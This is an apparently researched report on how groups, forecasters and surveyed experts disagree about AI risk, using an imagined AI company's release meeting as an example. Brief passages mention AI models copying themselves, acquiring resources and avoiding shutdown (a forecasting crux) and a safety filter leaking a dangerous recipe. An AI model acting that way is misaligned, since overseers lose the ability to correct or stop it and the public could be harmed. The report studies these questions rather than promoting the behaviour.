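The junior tester in the imagined company kept quiet about an alarming trial because he feared for his career. Most of these students' groups missed the best choice even though the students had nothing to fear from speaking up. A company could remove every penalty for speaking up and still launch without hearing about the trial, because the one person who saw it may not realise others need to know.

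Later experiments have repeatedly found the same problem. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Their main result, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, was that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. If that is a ratio of odds, the usual measure for yes-or-no results, groups that would be right 80% of the time with full information would be right about 33% of the time with divided information. Inviting more people may not help, since larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of the time on facts everyone already knew, without necessarily deciding better.

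A group might still choose badly after its members share all their evidence. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues describe the individual preference effect, in which someone who has formed a preference from partial facts keeps it after learning the rest. This gives the chair of a meeting some reason to circulate everyone's evidence in writing before asking anyone which option they favour.

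### Disagreement before the discussion

Stasser and Titus also expected groups to do better if their members began by disagreeing. In half of the groups with divided information, they gave two members facts that favoured B and two members facts that favoured C, hoping that the argument would bring out the case for A. But only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups in which every member's facts favoured B, a difference that could be due to chance.

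The manipulation may have failed. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that students often ignored the hints in their information packs, so at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of opinions. For their own experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked people what they preferred and used their answers to form the groups.

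The participants were students in groups of three, who acted as an airline's hiring committee and had to choose one of four pilots. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each member initially saw three good and three bad points about the best pilot, and four good and two bad points about each rival. The researchers analysed 135 groups, including 19 whose members had all the information, and all 19 of those chose the best pilot.

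| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The second row is the most relevant to the dispute over the launch. Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer, because people who disagreed had to explain their reasoning. Groups with any disagreement talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. Members of one unanimous group stated the same preference and ended the meeting without discussing any facts.

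So even if the researcher and the product head are both wrong about the launch, their argument could bring out a fact that supports the security lead's plan to protect the weights first. The size of this benefit is uncertain because there were so few groups. A rough 95% interval for the gain from 7% to 26% runs from 3 to 35 percentage points. The gain from having one member who was right is larger but harder to interpret, because the experimenters could not randomly assign who would prefer the best pilot. Members who picked that pilot from partial information may have differed from the others in ways that also helped their groups.

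Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found no further benefit from having three different opinions instead of two. Groups with a single dissenter succeeded 44% of the time, and groups in which everyone disagreed succeeded 43% of the time. In a 2002 experiment by some of the same researchers, half of the groups with three opinions succeeded, compared with only 5% of those with one dissenter. But in that experiment, three opinions about three candidates meant that someone always held the right one. For a company, going from no dissenter at a meeting to one probably matters more than adding others.

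### Playing the critic

When everyone already agrees, a manager can assign people to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticises a plan without having to offer another. In structured debate, or dialectical inquiry, one subgroup presents a plan and its assumptions, and a second builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The two then argue until they settle on assumptions that both can accept. Researchers usually compare these methods with a consensus procedure, in which members talk freely until everyone can support a decision.

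Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making*, compared structured debate, devil's advocacy and consensus by having groups of business students analyse a company and recommend a strategy. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of groups that used debate or devil's advocacy more highly than those of consensus groups. Debate also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more ready to accept the decision.

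The conflict procedures seem to make better use of members' individual abilities than consensus does. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), groups using either form of conflict produced significantly better recommendations than their average member had produced alone, but consensus groups did not. A company that puts several capable people on a safety committee and asks them to reach consensus may therefore get a recommendation no better than the average member would have produced alone.

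Lower acceptance would be a serious problem, because the people who lose an argument about safeguards often have to run them. Later experiments had mixed results on whether structured conflict lowers acceptance. In *Structured Conflict and Consensus Outcomes in Group Decision-Making*, 19 groups debated a managerial problem and 19 used the consensus procedure. The debating groups agreed more, accepted the decision more readily and were happier with their group. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, also found more satisfaction with the conflict procedures, among 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers playing a business simulation, and suggest that people enjoyed the debate. But when groups worked through computers in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, the consensus procedure again produced more acceptance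 and more willingness to continue, and the decisions were equally effective under both procedures.

Two problems weaken Chanin and Simko's evidence on decision quality. They counted higher spending on factories and research as a sign of long-term thinking, but a company can spend too much on either. They also tested each procedure with only two groups of managers. Together, these experiments justify trying structured criticism on an important decision, but they don't give managers a firm basis for predicting whether staff will resent it.

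All of these critics were acting. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, and her colleagues tested whether that matters by keeping the arguments the same and changing only what people believed about the person making them. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and read what appeared to be other people's arguments. Most of these people favoured low compensation, as the participant did. In two conditions, one person argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this was the person's own view, and others knew that the experimenter had asked for it.

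The experimenters then had participants list their thoughts about the case. Those who had read the devil's advocate tended to list thoughts that supported their original position, even though the arguments against it were word for word the same. Listening to an appointed critic can apparently leave people more attached to their plan, perhaps because they feel they have considered the other side.

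Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, went on to ask whether a better-designed devil's advocate could do as well as an authentic dissenter. Participants knew that the advocate held the assigned view in one version, knew that the advocate disagreed with it in another, and did not know what the advocate thought in a third. The authentic dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three, even the advocate who sincerely held the view and had merely been told to speak.

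Nemeth's explanation is that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, whereas "you can't argue with the person who's pretending" (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist). Someone who is pretending has no opinion to defend or give up, so others learn little from trying to persuade them. At the release meeting, the researcher can say which test result would change her mind, but an appointed critic would have to make one up.

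Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and someone who reads a dissenting view alone may react differently in a live argument. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested live groups, using 201 employees and managers instead of students. Each group of three either agreed or included a real dissenter, and some groups also had a devil's advocate. The researchers then observed which information the groups asked to see. Groups tend to ask for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

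Appointed critics may still be useful in groups that already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined whether groups of three, making a series of decisions, kept putting money into a failing course of action. Groups were less prone to this when they had both real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate. The formal role may give real dissenters a chance to speak that they would not otherwise take. A chair preparing for the release meeting should therefore look first for someone who actually doubts the launch, and use the devil's advocate procedure to give that person enough time. If nobody in the company has doubts, an outside reviewer is probably a better choice than a colleague assigned to object.

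### Lucky escapes

Disagreement also affects how people in a company interpret past incidents. Suppose a user gets half of a dangerous recipe from a model and then loses interest. The product head can say that the company released the model and nobody was hurt, while a researcher can say that the filter failed.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied how people react to near misses, in which only luck prevents a failure. In one experiment, participants judged a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. They all read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission succeeded, a flaw appeared but chance saved the spacecraft, or the flaw destroyed it. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the loss.

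In another task, participants controlled a vehicle on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on through threatening weather. Those who knew that the vehicle had survived such weather before were more willing to drive than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to the choice feeling less dangerous. Managers who have been through a near miss may therefore be more willing to take risks than managers who have not.

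Some of this confidence can be reasonable. If nobody knows how often vehicles fail in storms, each safe crossing is evidence that they fail less often. But managers would be wrong to draw the same lesson from an event that exposed a fault. Suppose they think their filter is equally likely to be sound, letting through one dangerous request in 1,000, or leaky, letting through one in ten. They check one such request at random and find that it got through, though the user did nothing with the answer. A leaky filter is 100 times more likely to produce this result, so they should now be 99% sure that the filter leaks. The user's inaction is not evidence about the filter, but if managers file the event under "no harm", they will trust the filter more even though it failed.

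The space-mission experiment also suggests that a company that rates managers by outcomes will promote those whose risky launches happened to go well, so more of them will be among the people approving its next launch. Reviewers can reduce this effect by judging each decision on what the manager knew at the time, before learning the outcome themselves. Companies could also sort incidents by what prevented the harm. An attack that a safeguard stopped is some evidence that the safeguard works, but one that failed because the attacker made a mistake should lead to the same investigation as a successful attack.

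### Two debates about AI risk

The tasks so far involved pilots, business strategies and spacecraft. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, has run two exercises in which people argued about AI itself, and for much longer.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. It ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions, and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, biology and related subjects. They estimated the probability of various disasters, first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning. Participants could earn money for arguments that persuaded others.

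After months of paid debate, the superforecasters and AI experts were barely any closer to agreement. The superforecasters' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the experts' was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.1% and 12%.

One possible reason was that people had not engaged with each other closely enough, since the tournament covered many subjects besides AI. The institute tested this in its second exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, writing questions for each other and debating the probability of an existential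 catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or something comparably final.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. By the end, participants could explain their opponents' views well, so misunderstanding cannot account for most of the gap.

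The organisers then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. Participants estimated how much each possible answer by 2030 would change their minds. The best question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

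The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. When the organisers asked about the next 1,000 years and included a broader set of bad outcomes, such as a severe and lasting fall in human well-being, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. A good part of the dispute was therefore about timelines. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive more slowly and thought that society would have time to respond. They also wanted strong evidence before predicting a sharp break with history, while the worried group thought that creating something more capable than people was already enough of a break.

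Conditional commitments depend on people agreeing to act on a warning sign. Given the 5% figure, a single alarming test probably won't change the product head's mind. But, like the managers with different timelines, people who disagree about the probability of a harm can still want the same safeguard if the harm is large enough. Even at the sceptics' 0.12%, a fully effective safeguard is worth buying if the harm is more than about 830 times its cost, as human extinction easily would be. Sceptics are more likely to object that the safeguard wouldn't work or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

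These estimates are dated. Participants in the tournament submitted their last forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second exercise began within weeks of GPT-4's release. In a 2025 follow-up on the tournament's early questions, the institute found that both groups had expected slower AI progress than occurred. People who work with today's models might give very different numbers. The finding that the groups barely persuaded each other is more durable, but it rests on two exercises by one institute, the second with only 22 people.

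### From the laboratory to the launch

Most of the groups in these experiments were students who had never met and who spent an hour or two on an invented problem. Colleagues can adjourn, request more data and meet again the next week, so they have more chances to discover what a junior tester saw. They also have histories with one another, and a manager who has heard a researcher object to the last three launches may dismiss her fourth objection without hearing her out.

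Higher stakes would not necessarily make groups share information better. In a hidden-profile experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had the same goals and were paid for good decisions, but most groups still chose the inferior option. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera found that members who had reason to compete held back more of the facts that only they knew, and were slower to abandon their first preference, than members who had reason to cooperate. People at an AI company compete for budgets and promotions, so the usual experiment, in which everyone wants the group to succeed, may understate how much they leave unsaid.

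The experiments also need a right answer, so that researchers can count how often groups find it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told participants that one pilot was clearly the best and that their task was to find out which. Nobody can assure a company deciding on a launch that one option is clearly the best. If the company delays and nothing happens, its researcher will believe the delay prevented harm, the product head will believe it wasted six weeks, and neither can check. Groups that know a solution exists have a reason to keep looking for it, whereas an executive can end a discussion about a launch whenever the case seems good enough.

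The forecasters debated a question with no known answer, but they had no decision to make. They could not delay a model, and a delay would not have cost them a bonus. This may have made it easier for them to be candid, but harder for the organisers to learn how their estimates would affect decisions in practice. A chief executive who raised an estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% would have to decide whether to act differently, and so might prefer not to revise it. A researcher who lowered hers might have to justify to her team the extra tests she had requested over the past year.

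## Surveys of experts, staff and managers

The forecasters who debated AI risk were a small, carefully chosen group. Surveys can reach people who would never spend eight weeks on a debate, but many recipients don't respond, and those who do may hold different views from those who don't.

### How far apart experts are

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who had studied, worked or published in machine learning, the technique behind today's AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The 111 people who replied (about 10%) were mostly academics. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human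 scientists.

Four of the statements roughly match disagreements at the imagined release meeting. The table shows each group's average rating.

| Disagreement | Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad the danger is | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| When it will arrive | "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
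| Whether a safeguard works | "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| What safety work costs | "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers and people in industry disagreed most about how serious the danger from AI is, and least about whether safety work is a waste of time. People in industry were the most likely to think the danger is overstated, but the least likely to call safety work a waste. Engineers who think safety researchers exaggerate the danger may therefore still support their tests.

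The averages suggest that only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry rated the statements. With groups this small, the one-point gap over timelines could easily be chance, though the two-point gap over the size of the danger is probably real. The timeline statement also mixes a date with a judgement, since two people who both expect AGI in ten years can disagree about whether that is too far away to worry about. None of the nine statements covered how much risk is acceptable.

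Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The product head could easily agree with both, since he may want someone to check for biological weapons and still think the researcher worries too much.

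The low response rate makes these percentages a weak guide to what AI experts in general believe. If 77% of the 10% who replied agreed with a statement, the share among everyone Field emailed could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on what the others thought. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey results aren't enough to tell where the true share lies. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to answer.

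Selection bias was stronger still in a February 2026 survey of attendees at a summit on existential risk. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who consented. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Their median estimate of when there would be an even chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

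One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, and then presented their survey answers as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers agreed that people at such an event would be unusually worried, but said that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

The objection is a good reason to distrust the 25%. Field cites a much larger survey of published AI researchers in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. At the summit, about three-quarters of respondents gave a chance of 14% or more. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but a company that polled only its safety team would probably get a similarly inflated average.

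Selection matters less for the spread of answers. Even in this like-minded group, estimates of the risk ran from 5% to 95%, and dates for AGI ran from 2027 to 2045. People who expected AGI sooner tended to think disaster more likely, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. A manager can therefore infer little from a colleague's timeline about how likely that colleague thinks disaster is.

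Timelines were more closely related to priorities. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing AI systems from taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Some of the disagreement was about definitions. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

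### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field suggests that experts may doubt the danger because they do not know the research on it. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being shut down. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

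Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

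Worry could equally lead people to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and people who join one are likely to be worried already and to learn safety terms there. Their answers could produce some of the correlation even if reading about safety changed nobody's mind. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use that to argue that worry comes from not understanding how the systems work, but that argument would be just as weak.

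Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

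The experiment was too small to rule out an effect. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so only a large difference would have been detectable. Five minutes of reading also doesn't make someone familiar with a field. But the sceptics in the eight-week debate barely changed their estimates either, even though they came to understand the other side's views. Unfamiliarity accompanies scepticism, but there is little evidence that it causes much of the scepticism. A company might have good reasons to teach its product managers about AI safety, but the course probably won't settle the argument about the launch.

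### What the argument is about

Ratings show that people disagree, but not which step in their reasoning they disagree about. Koçak and colleagues looked for that step by applying their five kinds of premise to interviews from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's guests have included many AI researchers and executives.

Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and a third combined the results. This gave 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs, and judged whether one person could hold both conclusions. For the 82% of pairs judged incompatible, they looked for contradictory premises, sorted them by kind, and separated root disagreements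 from derivative ones.

Differing causal beliefs made up 40% of the root disagreements over existential risk in an average pair of guests, differing forecasts 26%, differing beliefs about current facts 19% and differing evaluations 11%. But causal beliefs were also 29% of all the guests' premises, while forecasts were only 11%, so the guests disagreed more about forecasts relative to how often they came up.

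One pair was the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argued that AI would improve gradually, that defences would improve with it, and that people's own AI assistants would screen out manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter screens out junk email. Yampolskiy argued that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that humanity would get no second chance after an existential disaster. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

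Optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, while pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Someone could accept both arguments. So an optimist at a company who comes to expect powerful AI sooner has one less reason to be calm, but may still believe that engineers can control it.

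The mix of root disagreements also depends on the harm being discussed. In arguments about jobs, 48% were about forecasts. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions and human relationships, but there were too few conclusions to be sure.

Podcast guests aren't a random sample of AI experts or company staff, and they are talking to an audience. The models may also have sorted some disagreements wrongly. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but a model can extract two arguments correctly and still mislabel what divides them. One question the models classed as a forecast was whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, but the answer also depends on how well those measures work. The combined share of forecasts and causal beliefs, about two-thirds of the dispute, is therefore more reliable than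 the exact split between them.

Values probably matter more inside a company than they did on the podcast. Two guests can agree that extinction is unacceptable without saying whether they would accept a one in a thousand chance of it. When the researcher and the chief executive decide at the release meeting whether to launch, they have to answer that question, at least implicitly.

### Agreement on a list

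A survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, suggests that people can agree on safeguards despite other disagreements about AI risk. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 (55%) replied in April and May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 practices. On average, 85% agreed with a practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release and tests for dangerous capabilities.

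Even if everyone who didn't reply had objected to those tests, 54% of the people invited would still have supported them. But Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and think they probably favoured people they knew. Product managers and sales staff might have answered differently.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of their survey statements made agreement easier. One statement was that companies should take "extensive measures" to identify risks before release, and another was that a company should pause development if it found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A researcher and a product head could agree with both and still disagree about whether a particular model needs six more weeks of tests. Nobody disagreed that a "significant fraction" of employees should work on safety, but the phrase could mean 5% of staff or 50%.

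The statements also didn't specify when companies should adopt each practice. Schuett and colleagues note that some respondents may have had current practice in mind, while others were thinking of what companies should do as AGI approaches. People with very different risk timelines could therefore support the same safeguard but expect companies to adopt it years apart. When 21 of the invited experts met for a workshop, they named differing views on timelines as one obstacle to agreeing on best practices. They also mentioned competition, since a company might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did too.

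Support was weaker for some practices that would plainly restrict a company. A rule against releasing models much more capable than any existing ones drew the largest share of objections, 16%. The 25 respondents from AI companies supported pausing development less strongly than the others did, averaging 1.4 compared with 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. That difference could be due to chance, and 1.4 is still clear support. Across the whole list, people at AI companies agreed more strongly than academics did.

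Respondents' companies had not necessarily adopted the practices they supported. They supported having a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, but Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the leading companies had any of these at the time. The staff who answered may have lacked the authority to create them, or preferred to spend the money on something else.

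A security lead and a researcher might both call every safeguard essential but divide limited time between them quite differently. A survey could test for this by asking staff to make trade-offs. For example, a company might give each member of staff 100 imaginary days of work to divide between longer tests, a better filter, more secure storage for the model's weights and an earlier launch. It could also ask how many weeks of delay a particular test result would justify.

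### Whose timeline to trust

If colleagues disagree about when AI will become dangerous, a company could look at whose forecasts have been right so far. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader promised a result in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

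The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions from the 2022 tournament with outcomes on 38 questions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found evidence of errors in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey about tests of AI ability. The table gives examples from these sources.

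| Forecaster | Expected | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| Subject experts in the tournament | 8.6% chance of the same | July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a maths problem as hard as the famous Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
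| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Too slow |
| Respondents to the survey about 2025 | 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability | 82% | Too slow |
| Respondents to the same survey | 40% on FrontierMath | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |

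Superforecasters may have done badly here because they earned the title by forecasting other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the 60 on its current AI panel proved their accuracy in geopolitical tournaments. But in the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress on two other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024.

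Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd guessed that it would slow partway back to the older trend, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so a comparable rise from 10% would reach 20%, not 12%. A product head who sees a model go from 2% to 4% on the laboratory exercises could make the same mistake and conclude that the model had hardly improved.

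But assuming the fastest possible progress would also have been wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a development the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months. Epoch AI's respondents made forecasts that were close to the results on most tests. They most clearly underestimated hacking ability, and a company that expects slow progress there could lack the safeguards it needs.

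This record gives some support to the researcher's estimate of six months, over the product head's several years, for when a model will gain an ability. It doesn't show who is right about the danger, because someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about how soon people will use the ability to do harm. In the tournament, people who were more accurate on the short-run questions did not hold systematically different views on long-term risk. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

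Company leaders who have predicted AI progress well may have done so because they see unreleased models, or because they have reasons to sound optimistic and optimism happened to be right. A chief executive who correctly predicted one model's abilities has earned some trust in their predictions about the next model's abilities, but not about whether a filter will contain it.

Companies can also improve their forecasts without choosing one person to trust. In the tournament, the median of everyone's predictions was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Extending the current trend also beat most individuals, partly because many things on the list changed slowly. When Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer to a question about AI, many gave ranges so narrow that at most half of those ranges could be right. A product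 head who says "five to seven years" may need to widen the range considerably before anyone uses it to set a budget.

### Asking a company's own people

None of these surveys took a random sample of a frontier AI company's staff. Field's industry group was tiny, and the company employees Schuett and colleagues consulted were safety and governance experts. The 1,171 employees who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* chose to sign it, so their number doesn't measure their other colleagues' views.

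Even a survey with a perfect sample would not show whether people would act on their opinions. More than half of the AI researchers questioned in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). But a researcher could want every company to slow down and still oppose a delay at their own, for the reason the chief executive gives, that a less careful rival would get ahead. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a survey asking researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns. A company could ask its own staff something similar, such as which test result would make them refuse to work on a launch.

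Surveys of risk appetite at companies that adopt ordinary AI products need equally specific questions. If a bank with a chatbot that answers questions about loans asks its directors and branch managers whether they have a "low appetite" for AI risk, nearly everyone will probably say yes. The bank would learn more by asking how many wrong answers per 1,000 would justify withdrawing the chatbot, and how many they think it gives now. Suppose both groups would withdraw it at five, but the directors believe it gives two and the branch managers believe it gives ten. They have the same risk tolerance but disagree about the error rate, which the bank can check by reading a sample of conversations.

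Directors and managers may also interpret "ready" differently when a survey asks whether their company is ready for AI. At a bank, a director may think about the approved policy, while a branch manager may think about whether anyone has time to read the chatbot's transcripts. If 80% of directors and 40% of managers say the bank is ready, they may disagree about the bank itself or mean different things by the word. Asking both groups whether a named person checks the transcripts each week would help show which explanation is right.

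Staff who stay silent can distort an internal survey as badly as they can distort a meeting. If 60% of staff reply, and 70% of those say they would report a safety concern, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. People who expect punishment for speaking up have good reason not to reply. A promise of anonymity may not reassure a junior tester if the results list answers by team and rank and the team has only three junior testers.

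## Interviews with people who do safety and ethics work

Surveys can count the staff who say they would report a safety concern, but they rarely track what happens after someone reports one. Interviewers can ask who heard the concern, what those people wanted to see before acting, and whether the launch date moved. They have found that a concern can go unaddressed even when no one rejects it, as when a manager agrees that it matters, asks for more evidence, postpones the work until after the launch and then moves to another team.

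Most of this research is about "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and similar problems, usually in products that companies already sell. Little of it concerns frontier models. People who work on responsible AI face the same deadlines and budgets as researchers who test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, though the harms they argue about are easier to observe.

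### The first studies

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on 26 interviews from late 2019 with people at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did this work in their own time. Most often, the interviewees described employers that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some had left their organisations by October 2020.

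For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. They call the staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because these workers had little formal power and had to win support one colleague at a time.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers of all kinds whether a system they worked on had ever given them ethical concerns. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Many of the systems did not involve AI. The concerns ranged from a single bug to a company's reason for existing, and those that challenged more of the business were harder to resolve. One engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concerns, since he would have been asking the founders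 to close the company.

Companies have changed since then. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. They found that awareness had grown, companies had created specialist jobs, and some teams now routinely tested for unfairness. But more than 120 of the studies mention that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. That count shows how common the complaint is but not how much harm resulted, because it includes papers that mention the complaint only in passing.

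### From discovery to launch

Suppose a tester at a bank notices that a new version of its loan chatbot, due to launch in four weeks, seems to give more wrong answers to customers whose English is poor.

A junior tester at a bank who has a concern first needs to find someone whose job is to listen. One person who raised such topics told Rakova and colleagues that coworkers responded with "Whose job is this?" The bank may have a specialist team that product staff don't know about. Ali and colleagues put the question to ten product managers at big technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Seniority also helps, so the tester might do better to find a senior colleague who will speak for her. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave would find out whose opinion carried most weight in a product team before he presented his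 results to it.

Teams may also start making decisions before any formal review. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a study that followed the Slack and email channels of a team building a product on a language model. The team accepted trade-offs and changed its priorities in everyday messages. A tester who waits for the review meeting to raise a concern may find that her colleagues have already decided.

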